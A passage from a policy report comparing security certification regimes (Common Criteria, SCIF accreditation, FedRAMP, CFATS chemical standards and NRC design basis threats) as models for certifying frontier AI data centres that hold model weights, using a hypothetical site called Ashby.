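| LPS 1175 | The certification body's own testers | A model of door, wall, fence or similar barrier | Subject to periodic audits of the maker | Two people with 25 kilograms of tools each |

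Common Criteria's limit is lower than the word "high" suggests. An attack by one expert who works for seven months with public documents, standard equipment and unlimited access scores 19 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 25 is "beyond high", so a product that this attack can break can still hold VAN.5. RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 people and a year, and even an OC3 group of ten professionals could plausibly exceed 24 points. The Swedish certification body notes that evaluators don't have to test for attacks beyond the stated attack potential, so a VAN.5 certificate is not evidence that a product would resist a state, although the product might.

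Grades for physical barriers also leave out the most capable attackers. LPS 1175 doesn't cover attacks with vehicles, firearms or explosives, and RAND's experts thought armed break-ins first became feasible at OC4. Schneider Electric and LMU read IEC level 4 as covering states. But its term "extended resources" could describe 100 people or 1,000, and assessors mostly check whether the owner has met a list of requirements, without running the campaign that the definition describes.

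### From certified parts to a certified site

A product laboratory can do destructive tests that a running data centre could not allow. It can cut a door in half, ask the manufacturer for another and test again. Another laboratory can repeat the tests on an identical copy, and the manufacturer can spread the cost of testing over thousands of sales. Ashby has only one hall, and its developer won't let anyone saw through the wall or crash the management network during a training run. A laboratory could instead attack a sample wall panel or a spare server, which would give useful evidence about those parts.

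Staff with inside knowledge and access make the results harder to carry over. Suppose an attack on a device takes an expert a month, needs specialised equipment and a few hours' access, and depends on design secrets that only a few employees know. It scores 26, including 11 for the secrets and 1 for the access. That is "beyond high", so the device can hold VAN.5. If Ashby employs an engineer who already knows the secrets and works beside the device every day, the same attack scores only 14 for that engineer, which is the bottom of "moderate".

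Good guarding can make a flaw in a product impossible to exploit. Common Criteria gives the example of an attack that needs two weeks of undetected physical access at a site with regular patrols. The window of opportunity is "none", so the attack is impossible however skilled the attacker is. The same flaw becomes exploitable if the patrols stop or somebody connects the device to a network. A laboratory can specify patrols as a condition of the certificate, but only someone at the site can check that they take place.

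Connections between parts can also create weaknesses that none of the parts has alone, so Common Criteria has separate evaluation rules for combined products. For example, an operating system may pass because a vulnerable service is switched off, then become vulnerable when another program needs that service switched on. Ashby would have thousands of such combinations, and staff would change some of them every day as they replaced failed hardware.

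The same certified parts can stop intruders in one arrangement and fail in another, even when every part works perfectly. Suppose Ashby has two barriers, each rated F5, and its guards arrive five minutes after an alarm, the longest delay the draft SL5 standard allows for an unlocked hall. If a sensor on the outer barrier detects the first blow, the intruders still have up to ten minutes of work ahead, and the guards should arrive in time. If the only sensor is between the barriers, the intruders have five minutes of work left and may get in at about the time the guards arrive. If the only sensor is inside the hall, the guards arrive too late.

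A certifier therefore can't add up the ratings of Ashby's parts to rate the whole site. If attackers can choose their route, the site is at most as hard to breach as the easiest route, so a stronger wall doesn't make up for a weak gateway. Common Criteria also notes that several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination.

Certified parts can still save a site assessor a lot of work. *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* (2026) describes ISASecure's new scheme, in which certified products only "partially fulfill" the requirements for a site. Certification shows that the equipment has the necessary features, so the assessor can go straight to checking whether the owner uses them. AI sites could divide the work in the same way. Laboratories would test gateways, doors and the security features of accelerators once for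 every buyer, and site assessors would concentrate on connections, staff and daily changes.

Schemes that cover whole buildings exist, but they are a poor match for protecting model weights. BSI's *Information technology data centre facilities and infrastructures building construction* sets requirements for data centre buildings using classes of physical security, but these classes exist "in support of availability", and a thief can copy weights without interrupting service. BRE came closer with SABRE, which gave buildings a star rating for security against credible threats. The Security Institute, which ran it, stopped offering it after 31 August 2025, and BREEAM's *Security rating scheme* reported that BRE had not yet accepted an alternative. The notice gives no reason, so the closure is weak evidence about whether buildings can be graded. It does show a risk for developers, because a scheme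 could close before the data centre it was meant to certify is finished.

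## Secure rooms and clouds for US government data

Even when a site uses certified products, somebody must still judge the site as a whole. The US government has done this for its own sensitive data for years, using two very different systems. An official judges each room that holds intelligence material against building rules that apply to all such rooms. For cloud services, a programme called FedRAMP sorts systems into tiers so that many agencies can rely on one review.

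### Approving a room for intelligence material

US agencies and their contractors may handle some kinds of intelligence only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Most look like ordinary offices apart from their locks, heavy doors and lack of phones, according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set the current rules in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), better known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705.

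A company can't simply apply for a SCIF. It needs a government sponsor, usually an agency that has given it a contract, as the builder Adamo Security explains in *An overview of what’s required for the construction of a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility*. The later steps come from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) and ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010):

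1. The agency's accrediting official and the site's security manager assess the likely threats, the site's weaknesses and the value of what it will hold. They also find out who occupies the neighbouring buildings.
2. The security manager writes a construction security plan, which covers matters such as who may work on the site and how guards will search them. The official must approve this plan before anyone awards the building contract, and must approve the final design before work starts.
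3. During construction, the security manager inspects the work and reports any violation of the plan to the official within three business days.
4. The official or a delegate inspects the finished room and reviews its operating procedures and emergency plans. A specialist checks the protection against emanations.
5. If satisfied, the official issues a letter of accreditation, which lists every approved departure from the rules.
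6. The agency re-evaluates the room from time to time, depending on the threat, the sensitivity of the work and the room's security record. Major building work, or a change in the threat, requires a new accreditation under the latest rules.

Since 2022, the letter must also state an expiry date if there is one, according to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*.

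ICD 705 makes site-by-site certification more predictable by involving the official before the builder orders materials. At Ashby, the developer would learn what the official thought of the public road while there was still time to move the hall.

### Common rules and local judgement

Under the technical rules, a standard SCIF wall has three layers of plasterboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, with sound insulation and sealant along the top and bottom. The builder must add steel mesh or plywood if staff leave secret material out in the room and nothing outside the room would slow or reveal an intruder.

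If a site has an outer layer of security, such as a fenced compound with a guarded gate, the official may allow the builder to use the standard wall and guards to take up to 15 minutes to answer an alarm. Ashby's developer could therefore choose between a better fence and a stronger wall, and could read about both options before hiring an architect.

Under ICD 705, the specialist requires shielding against emanations if signals from the room would still be too strong at the edge of the surrounding area that security staff can inspect. A site in the middle of a large estate might therefore need much less shielding than Ashby, which has a road 40 metres away. Less shielding is safe only if the specialist correctly judges what an eavesdropper's equipment can pick up. The draft SL5 standard instead sets the same shielding figure for every site.

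A builder may also meet a rule by other means if the official confirms that the result is at least as secure. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center does not allow this for some equipment, such as certain combination locks, because it relies on tests of that exact type. It also warns that prefabricated rooms may not qualify for accreditation, even if manufacturers advertise them as built to SCIF standards.

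A room needs a waiver if it falls short of the rules or exceeds them. The agency head or one named senior official decides on waivers, and ODNI does not allow that person to be the accrediting official. An accrediting official who wants to help a late project through therefore has to persuade someone else. Requiring waivers for rooms that exceed the rules probably restrains officials who would otherwise keep adding their own requirements.

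Building rules for secure rooms (SCIFs) abroad depend on the location's threat rating. In countries with a low or medium technical threat, trained observers start watching uncleared workers when construction of the SCIF or its main utilities begins. Where the threat is high, they start earlier if builders are working on public areas next to the room. These ratings come close to pre-certified levels because the stated threat determines which published requirement applies, but they describe the danger of a place and don't specify the attacker's budget or headcount.

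### Sharing rooms, and upgrading old ones

Common rules are supposed to let agencies share secure rooms. ODNI's *ICS 705-1* requires every intelligence agency to accept a SCIF that another has accredited without waivers. An agency that moves into another's SCIF signs an agreement with the host and normally pays for any changes it needs.

Spangler and Adler, two security veterans, write in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that agencies often distrust one another's secure rooms and make companies wait for permission to share them. They also think officials have largely stopped assessing risk and now just check compliance, with "an equal chance of under-protecting some facilities while overprotecting others". Their article is an opinion piece and has no figures on how often agencies refuse to share. Their claim about compliance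 is still plausible, because an official who followed a checklist is easier to defend after a leak than one who used judgement.

Accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, according to the lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) in *Leasing SCIF Space*. The property company Cushman & Wakefield, in *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Neither firm explains its figures, but a developer should probably allow at least a year. Fisher adds that building a SCIF costs several times as much as ordinary office space.

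In 2010 ODNI let agencies keep using existing SCIFs under the rules that applied when they were last accredited. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered every SCIF to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, because China and Russia had become much better at intercepting signals and getting past security systems. Companies spent most of that year deciding which older rooms were worth the cost of upgrading, and Stolley and colleagues warned that upgrading a room could cost more than rebuilding it.

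On 4 May 2026 the government withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans, which many contractors had used to prepare for the 2028 date. Cushman & Wakefield reports that the 2021 specification still applies and that a revised version is coming, which will also cover existing rooms. Contractors that upgraded promptly might now have to upgrade again, while those that waited have kept their money. Operators of AI sites would also learn to wait if a regulator set deadlines for new security levels and then dropped them.

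### One review for many agencies

The White House budget office created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, in 2011 so that federal agencies moving their computing to commercial clouds would not each have to check the security of the same services. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme.

*Cloud Security* (2024), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the traditional FedRAMP process. A cloud provider writes a security plan and hires an approved outside assessor to test the service and report the findings. The provider then lists the problems it still has to fix. An agency that wants the service reviews all this and decides whether to authorise it. FedRAMP's own office then checks the assessment and adds the service to a public list. Other agencies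 can reuse the evidence, but each still decides for itself whether to use the service.

By April 2023 the list held 300 services, and the 24 largest agencies had used FedRAMP for 1,478 authorisations. That is about five per service, so agencies were reusing a lot of work.

The company under review chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Government reviewers are supposed to catch what the assessor misses, but they can also come under pressure. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit.”*, investigated the approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data. In late 2024 reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" because Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers, but FedRAMP still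 approved the service.

In *The Federal Government Just Told You Its Cloud Security Process Is Broken*, the software vendor Kiteworks summarises the investigation's explanation that FedRAMP could not reject GCC High because too many agencies already depended on it. The reviewers had seen the problem, so a better assessor would not have helped. A regulator inspecting Ashby after the developer had spent billions on it would face similar pressure, which is another reason to approve the design before construction.

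After approval, providers must keep sending agencies evidence to review, such as the results of scans for software flaws. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out this monitoring for only three. Most had a plan, but they did not always review what the provider sent. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, but they show that security problems can go unnoticed even when providers must report.

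### Tiers based on harm

FedRAMP's traditional tiers depend on how much damage a breach would do to an agency's operations, its assets or individuals. The last column shows how the 1,478 authorisations divided among the tiers.

| Tier | Expected harm | Share of authorisations, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 7 per cent |
| Moderate | Serious | 76 per cent |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 17 per cent |

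A breach here can mean a leak, tampering or a loss of service, so these tiers cover more kinds of harm than RAND's levels, which deal only with theft. But they aren't based on who might attack. A cloud that runs an ambulance dispatch system and one that holds the weights of a model with military uses could both belong in the high tier. Criminals might attack the dispatch system for a ransom, while a foreign intelligence service might spend $10 million and a year trying to steal the weights. Defences good enough for the first cloud could easily fail in the second.

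The harm from a breach is easier to estimate than the threat from attackers. An agency knows what would happen if its records leaked, but it may not know which foreign intelligence services want them or what those services can do. A tier based on harm also stays the same when attackers improve. If AI agents make small groups more dangerous, a dispatch system in the high tier still belongs there, although the programme may need to strengthen that tier's controls.

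A security level defined by "severe or catastrophic" harm is hard to test consistently because it doesn't specify what kind of attacker to imitate. Two teams could attack the same service with very different effort and both call it secure. A team checking a site against RAND's SL3, by contrast, knows that it should imitate up to ten professionals with $1 million.

A certification scheme could choose the level a model needs according to the harm its theft could cause, much as Google DeepMind's framework does, and define each level by the attacker a data centre must withstand. The definition of harm would have to change, however, because a stolen model could do most of its damage to people with no connection to the agency or company that lost it.

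The Defense Department has its own impact levels for clouds, based mainly on the sensitivity of the data. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, levels 4 and 5 cover more sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Level 6 clouds use separate infrastructure and staff with security clearances. A private developer's weights don't fit naturally on this scale because nobody has classified them, even if a foreign state wants them more than most secret documents.

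### Costs, delays and agencies that went around the system

GAO asked agencies and providers what FedRAMP had cost them between 2020 and 2022. Most agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service fell between $69,000 and $400,000, and the highest was $706,000. Eight providers gave figures from $300,000 to $3.7 million, but the range is hard to interpret because they counted different things. One provider reported $367,000 for its assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million, including its staff and the upgrades it needed to pass.

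Even the highest of these figures would be trivial for a company building a frontier data centre, and delay would hurt it more. Agencies and providers told GAO that they waited too long for replies, that some providers were unprepared and that assessors were inconsistent. Providers also struggled to find an agency willing to sponsor them.

As applications piled up, FedRAMP eventually moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and narrowed its final review (FedRAMP, 2025). Reviewers began checking whether agencies had enough information to make their own decisions, instead of trying to eliminate every risk. This probably shortened the queue, but it also left more of the judgement to agencies that don't always read their monitoring reports.

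In *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), GAO found that 15 of 24 agencies at least sometimes used services that FedRAMP had not authorised. One of them used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 between them, according to Nextgov's *Audit* (2019). In late 2022, nine agencies still reported using unauthorised services, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP. Officials at two agencies told GAO that some of these services met specific needs and that others were in use before FedRAMP existed. GAO also blamed the White House budget office for not checking whether agencies followed the rule.

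### What FedRAMP 20x has changed

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign meant to cut approval times by up to half. Providers traditionally described their controls in long documents. Under 20x, their systems automatically produce security measurements, called Key Security Indicators, and keep producing them after approval. According to MeriTalk, the first pilot, for low-impact services, showed that approval could take less than two months.

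FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that the new route was open to providers generally. The programme will stop taking new applications under the old process on 11 June 2027. Four classes replace the three tiers. Classes B, C and D roughly match low, moderate and high, and A is a new entry level. FedRAMP now calls its own approval "certification" to distinguish it from an agency's decision to use a service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A provider can also seek certification directly from the programme, which should help companies that can't find an agency sponsor.

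*Time for a Change*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that under the new rules providers must largely define and justify their own security methods instead of following exact instructions. A list of "accepted weaknesses" also replaces the schedule that providers had to keep for fixing known problems, because, according to FedRAMP, they mostly used those schedules to live with weaknesses for a long time. FedRAMP is thus moving from a fixed list towards individual argument, while SCIF officials, if Spangler and Adler are right, have moved towards a fixed list.

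By early November 2026, FedRAMP had issued seven class A certificates under the full 20x process and one class C certificate, to the AI company Perplexity. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT held a class C certificate from the pilot and that nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. No service had yet reached class D, so although the reform can speed up approval of less sensitive services, it remains unproven for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

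### What would work at a commercial training site

A FedRAMP certificate for ChatGPT mainly concerns the government data that the service handles, rather than OpenAI's model weights. FedRAMP's tiers were not built to measure the loss if an intruder copied the weights without touching any agency's files. OpenAI may also have trained the model in a different data centre, which the certificate doesn't cover.

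Ashby couldn't get a SCIF accreditation either, because it holds no classified data and has no agency to sponsor it. The draft SL5 standard keeps ICD 705's construction requirements but drops its independent official, whose role may be more useful. A scheme for AI sites could keep that role by having one outside body approve designs and finished buildings, and another decide on exceptions. If each certificate listed its exceptions, as a SCIF's accreditation letter does, customers could see which sites had met the standard in full.

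The technical rules would need much more work. SCIF walls stop people from breaking in or overhearing conversations, but a thief would most likely try to take Ashby's weights over the network. Automated measurements like those FedRAMP 20x requires suit that risk better. Ashby's systems could continuously report the cap on outgoing data, the number of accounts that can reach the weights and any new remote connection, including one for the cooling contractor. They could not detect that an employee had taken a bribe, so inspectors would still have to visit.

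Developers would also need a reason to take part. FedRAMP offers access to federal customers, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists extending it to AI developers as one option. But a developer that trains models mainly for its own use may not care about selling to the government.

Governments can also come to see outside certification as a burden. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended a rule, due to start four months later, that would have required many contractors holding sensitive unclassified data to pass an independent assessment. The memo suspending the rule was titled "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion", and contractors must still assess themselves (Holland & Knight, 2026).

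The Pentagon's scheme and FedRAMP both handle many companies or services. Far fewer sites train frontier models, so a small team of officials could review each one without creating a similar queue. Sharing one decision among many users would also save less work at a site with a single owner. The harder problem would be hiring reviewers who understand accelerator clusters well enough to challenge the developer's engineers, and paying them enough to stay.

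## Chemical plants: risk tiers with a security plan for each site

Chemical plants are usually privately owned, but an attack on one could kill people who live nearby. Poor security there therefore endangers outsiders, as it does at a frontier AI developer, whereas secure rooms and government clouds hold the government's own data. From 2007 to 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) regulated the most dangerous chemical sites under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Each site normally wrote its own security plan for DHS to review. From June 2015, lower-risk sites could instead adopt measures that DHS had prescribed. Similar sites could therefore choose either approach under the same regulator, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two.

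### From a list of chemicals to an approved plan

The rules set a threshold quantity for each of 322 chemicals. Any site that held that much of one had to report it, so the programme applied to food factories, universities and warehouses as well as chemical works. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that about 3,200 of some 45,000 sites handling hazardous chemicals were high-risk in 2023.

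GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) and a later report with the same title, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2017), describe the standard process:

1. The owner filled in an online form giving the site's location, its chemicals and their quantities.
2. DHS decided whether the site was high risk. If so, it provisionally placed the site in one of four tiers, with tier 1 the most dangerous.
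3. The owner identified what an attacker might target and how well the site protected it. DHS then set the final tier.
4. The owner wrote a security plan showing how the site met 18 performance standards, on matters such as its perimeter, access control and cybersecurity.
5. DHS reviewed the plan, sent inspectors to check that it suited the site, and approved it if they were satisfied.
6. Inspectors came back later to see whether the owner had carried out the plan.

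The standards specified results and left the methods to the owner. For instance, one standard required a site to secure and monitor its perimeter, and the owner could propose any combination of fences, patrols and cameras that DHS found good enough for the site's tier. An owner could also submit a security programme from a trade association or another public authority if DHS judged it equivalent.

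Like FedRAMP's tiers, these depended mostly on the harm an attack could do. In 2013 GAO criticised DHS for counting mainly deaths and injuries, while ignoring economic damage and how easy each site was to attack. The scores also relied on what owners reported. According to Chemical Processing's *Flaws Undermine CFATS Monitoring*, GAO estimated in 2015 that 44 per cent of some 6,400 sites with toxic chemicals had misreported a distance that DHS used to judge the danger. DHS later began checking the reports, revised its scoring and asked roughly 27,000 sites to resubmit their information. A regulator that set security levels for AI sites based on what developers said about their models would need similar checks.

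### How the queue grew, and how DHS cleared it

DHS published its rules in April 2007 but didn't begin telling sites that it had approved their plans until December 2012. By then it had devoted about $442 million to the programme. An internal memo leaked in 2011 blamed an overcomplicated review process and trouble hiring people with the right skills for the delays. It also said that DHS had not yet worked out how to inspect sites after approval.

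In April 2013 GAO counted about 3,120 security plans awaiting review. DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, so GAO estimated that the reviews would take another seven to nine years. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2014) reports that DHS actually approved an average of 28 a month between October 2012 and November 2013.

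Plans were delayed partly because specialists had been reviewing each one in turn, so a plan could get stuck with any of them. DHS had them review different parts at the same time instead. It also updated its guidance and introduced a new case-tracking system. By April 2015 about 900 plans remained, and GAO expected DHS to finish them in nine to 12 months. That is 75 to 100 a month, more than twice the rate DHS had expected two years earlier. In 2016 DHS reported that it had eliminated the backlog.

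So DHS kept site-by-site review but made it much faster. It is harder to tell whether the faster reviews were as thorough. DHS began inspecting sites with approved plans in September 2013, but GAO found in 2015 that DHS still had no documented procedure for dealing with owners who didn't follow their plans.

GAO reports that more than 3,000 sites that DHS had placed in a tier left the programme between 2007 and 2015 because they were no longer high risk. They had changed their chemicals or processes, or held smaller quantities. Some probably did so for business reasons, but removing a dangerous chemical makes a plant safer than guarding it well does. An AI developer has fewer such options, because it can't train a model without holding the weights, though it can keep fewer copies.

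### The expedited route

In December 2014, while the queue for approval was still long, Congress ordered DHS to create the Expedited Approval Program for sites in tiers 3 and 4, the two lower-risk tiers. Congress wanted to speed up approvals and spare small companies the work of designing a security plan. DHS had 180 days to write the requirements, and in May 2015 it published guidance containing 157 measures.

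| | Standard plan | Expedited plan |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible sites | All four tiers | Tiers 3 and 4 |
| Security measures | The owner proposes them | DHS prescribes them, though the owner may explain a substitute |
| Inspection before approval | Yes | No |
| If the plan falls short | The owner revises it and tries again | The site must switch to one of the other routes |
| Inspection after approval | Yes | Yes, with the first planned about a year later |

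The owner ticked a box for each applicable measure already in place and promised to add any others within 12 months. One measure required the site to start extra precautions within eight hours of a threat warning. The owner also had to certify the plan under penalty of perjury.

DHS made some measures in expedited plans strict because nobody would visit the site before the plan was approved. Under a standard plan, an owner could propose searching a random sample of vehicles, and DHS could examine whether that was enough. DHS officials told GAO that they couldn't judge such a scheme from an expedited plan alone, so expedited plans required guards to screen every vehicle before it crossed the perimeter. At Ashby, where failed hardware needs constant replacement, a similar rule would mean searching every delivery van, even if well-designed sampling would be nearly as safe.

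By April 2017, only two of the 2,496 eligible sites had used the expedited route. Both were small operations that stored one regulated chemical and had little security expertise. They liked being told exactly what to do, and a contractor estimated that one of them had saved $2,500 to $3,500 in consulting fees. One of the two sites later left the programme because DHS decided it was no longer high risk.

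### Why almost nobody used it

DHS officials thought timing might be the main reason. When the expedited route opened, DHS had already approved standard plans for about 61 per cent of eligible sites, and most of the others had submitted one. A year later, 2,194 of the 2,244 sites in tiers 3 and 4 had submitted a standard plan or an equivalent programme, 49 had submitted nothing and one had used the expedited route. Most owners would have had to discard finished work to switch, and they would have saved little time because the backlog was nearly gone.

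GAO asked 11 industry organisations for their views. Five thought the timing had reduced interest, and six said the prescriptive measures had probably put some sites off. Five considered at least some of the measures too strict for lower-risk sites. But four said clear instructions could attract some owners, particularly small companies without security staff. GAO didn't choose a representative sample, so these numbers don't measure how common each view was.

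Some owners also valued the inspection that the expedited route left out, because inspectors gave them useful information about their security. The risk of a perjury charge may have discouraged others, though it didn't worry the two owners who signed.

The low take-up is therefore weak evidence against fixed requirements. Owners who rejected the expedited route may have disliked the measures themselves, the lack of an inspection, having to sign a form under penalty of perjury, or having only one chance to submit a plan. A fairer test would have offered both routes from the start and included an inspection in each.

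The expedited route also differed from a pre-certified level because DHS did not tie the route's measures to an attacker with a stated budget or number of people. Only one site had enrolled when DHS reported to Congress in 2016, so DHS said it could hardly assess the route's effect on security.

### Guidance left unchanged for a decade

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2020), the guidance was seven pages of a May 2009 document and gave only a broad overview of possible precautions. GAO also found that inspectors' cybersecurity training didn't follow some key training practices.

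One advantage of specifying results instead of methods is that a standard requiring owners to secure their computers never becomes wrong. But the owner of a small plant and the inspector still need to know what counts as secure this year. If the guidance is old, a careful owner may prepare for the wrong attacks, and two inspectors may reach different judgments on what it doesn't cover. The guidance for site-by-site certification therefore needs regular updates, as fixed levels do. AI sites would need them far more often than once a decade, because it took only months for AI agents to change what a novice hacker can do.

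### The end of the programme

The 2014 law authorised CFATS for only four years, so Congress had to renew it to keep the programme going. In 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported, and the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July.

The programme had not returned by September 2026. Owners now decide how much security they need. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, can no longer make sites report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. It still offers voluntary advice under the name ChemLock but has cut most of its on-site assessments. GAO found that the number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 financial years.

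CISA officials and the companies GAO interviewed considered the end of staff vetting the most serious loss. The programme had checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches, at a cost of about $500,000 a year. Companies can't run these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but DHS rejected this in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. AI developers would face the same obstacle if they relied on government vetting and the government stopped providing it.

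CISA also lost much of what it had learned about individual sites. Companies told GAO that their former contacts at the agency had known their facilities well. When an illegal campfire spread to one plant's perimeter fence, a CISA official brought together the police, firefighters, other local services and the railway company next door. The plant's managers said they wouldn't have known whom to call. GAO interviewed only six companies, but their accounts suggest that site-by-site certification is weakened when experienced reviewers leave, because they take a lot of knowledge with them. Owners can still use a published list of measures after the staff have gone, even if nobody enforces it.

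Nobody can now say with much confidence how much the programme improved security. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), GAO urged DHS to measure how much the programme had reduced the sites' vulnerability. CISA has not assessed the effect of ending the programme, and GAO found the old inspection records too unreliable to use in its latest review. Inspectors did find problems while the programme lasted, including unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks.

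### From thousands of plants to a few dozen data centres

The long queue at DHS is a poor guide to how long AI sites would wait. Suppose there are 40 frontier training sites, and each takes ten times as much work to review as a chemical plant. A team that could approve 30 chemical plans a month could review three AI sites a month and finish all 40 in just over a year.

The delay before DHS approved any plans is more worrying. Hiring specialists, writing guidance and designing inspections take time even if there is only one site to review. DHS took more than five years to approve its first plans, and a developer could build and fill a data centre in much less time. A government that wants to certify AI sites individually would have to assemble its reviewers and test its process before the first application arrives.

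AI training sites also resemble each other more than a university laboratory, a food factory and a fertiliser warehouse do. Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes and found that prescriptive rules can work well where organisations operate in similar ways. One set of requirements for accelerators, network gateways and access to weights could suit most frontier developers, and a reviewer could handle local matters such as Ashby's road and cooling contractor. This similarity makes fixed levels more practical, although the small number of sites also makes individual review more practical.

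Frontier developers can afford security experts, and a saving of $3,500 would be negligible to them. For them, the main attraction of fixed levels is knowing the requirements before they design a building. CFATS provides little evidence about that benefit because its expedited route opened so late.

A regulator of AI sites should decide at the start how to measure the results. For example, the same team of testers could attack sites certified under each approach and record how far they got and how long it took. The comparison would be rough because there are so few sites, but it would be more useful than anything DHS collected from thousands of chemical plants.

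## Nuclear power plants: one fixed attacker, with states left out

Whereas the chemical programme sorted plants mainly by the harm an attack could do, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, starts from the attacker. It defines a "design basis threat", the attacker that every operator must show its plant could defeat. Each operator then writes a security plan for its own site, which the NRC reviews. The NRC thus combines a fixed attacker with site-by-site certification, and it checks the result by staging mock assaults on the plants.

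### The attacker on paper

Design basis threats have been in the NRC's rules since 1979. The one for power plants covers sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must plan for sabotage and for theft of their highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* describes the saboteurs:

- They are well trained, have military skills and are "willing to kill or be killed".
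- They may attack in one group or several, through one entrance or several, and may use stealth or deception.
- They have inside help from someone who passes on information, disables alarms or joins the fighting.
- They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents.
- They have land and water vehicles, and may combine the assault with a vehicle bomb on either.

The plant must also plan for a threat from its own staff and for "a cyber attack", which the published rule doesn't describe further. The rule also omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. The NRC keeps such details in unpublished "adversary characteristics documents", according to its *Design Basis Threat* (2005).

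The secrecy makes sense, since a terrorist who knew how many attackers plants prepare for could bring a few more. But it also keeps the public from judging whether the number is high enough. RAND, by contrast, published the headcounts and budgets of the attackers it describes for AI. An AI regulator could publish the attacker's general resources, so that builders and chip makers know what to design for, and keep particular tools and tactics secret.

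### How the threat changed after 2001

The NRC tightened its requirements by order before it rewrote the rule. In February 2002 it ordered plants to take interim measures and identified weaknesses such as access by modem. In April 2003 it issued a second order, which revised the threat that plants had to defend against and added characteristics of cyberattacks.

In 2005, Congress told the NRC what to consider when permanently revising its assumptions about attackers. The revised rule took effect in April 2007. It expanded attackers' assumed ability to work in several teams and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The rule also explicitly included cyberattacks.

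The 2003 order came 19 months after the September 2001 attacks, while the permanent rule took more than five and a half years. A scheme for AI sites would need something like the faster route, because AI agents can change attackers' capabilities within months.

In their votes on the revision, the NRC commissioners described the threat as the features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". It therefore depends partly on intelligence about terrorists and partly on a judgement about what a company can be asked to do, and isn't meant to be the worst attack anyone can imagine.

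### The attacks left to the government

Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, operators don't have to take measures specifically against attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts*, the source of this wording, repeats the exclusion in the NRC's new licensing rules for reactors, published in March 2026.

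The exclusion dates from 1967. Paul Siegel, a Florida resident, had objected to new reactors within reach of Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, replied that it was not practicable to build a plant that could survive the full range of modern weapons. It said that defending the country against foreign enemies was a job for the armed forces and security agencies, and that the whole nation shared the risk to its important industrial sites. It also thought a licensing hearing was a poor place to predict a foreign attack, because doing so would be highly speculative and depend on military secrets. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission and United States of America* (1968).

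The exact limit of the operator's duty is unclear because the exclusion depends on who the attackers are, while the design basis threat depends on what they can do. A foreign commando team could carry the same rifles and explosives as a terrorist group, and the guards could not tell them apart. The words "or other person" in the exclusion could even cover a terrorist group, yet the NRC clearly expects plants to defeat well-armed terrorists.

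In practice, the attackers' means matter more than their nationality. The plant has to be able to stop any team no stronger than the design basis threat, whoever sent it. The government is responsible for defending against stronger attacks.

Aircraft were the main point of dispute after 2001. The published threat includes vehicles on land and water but not aircraft. Critics wanted plants to prepare for a hijacked airliner, while the NRC left active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal agencies. Both sides had a reasonable case, since a power company can't shoot down an airliner but can put up barriers or move vital equipment. The government's responsibility for air defence therefore doesn't settle what the company should do to protect the plant itself.

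### Staged attacks

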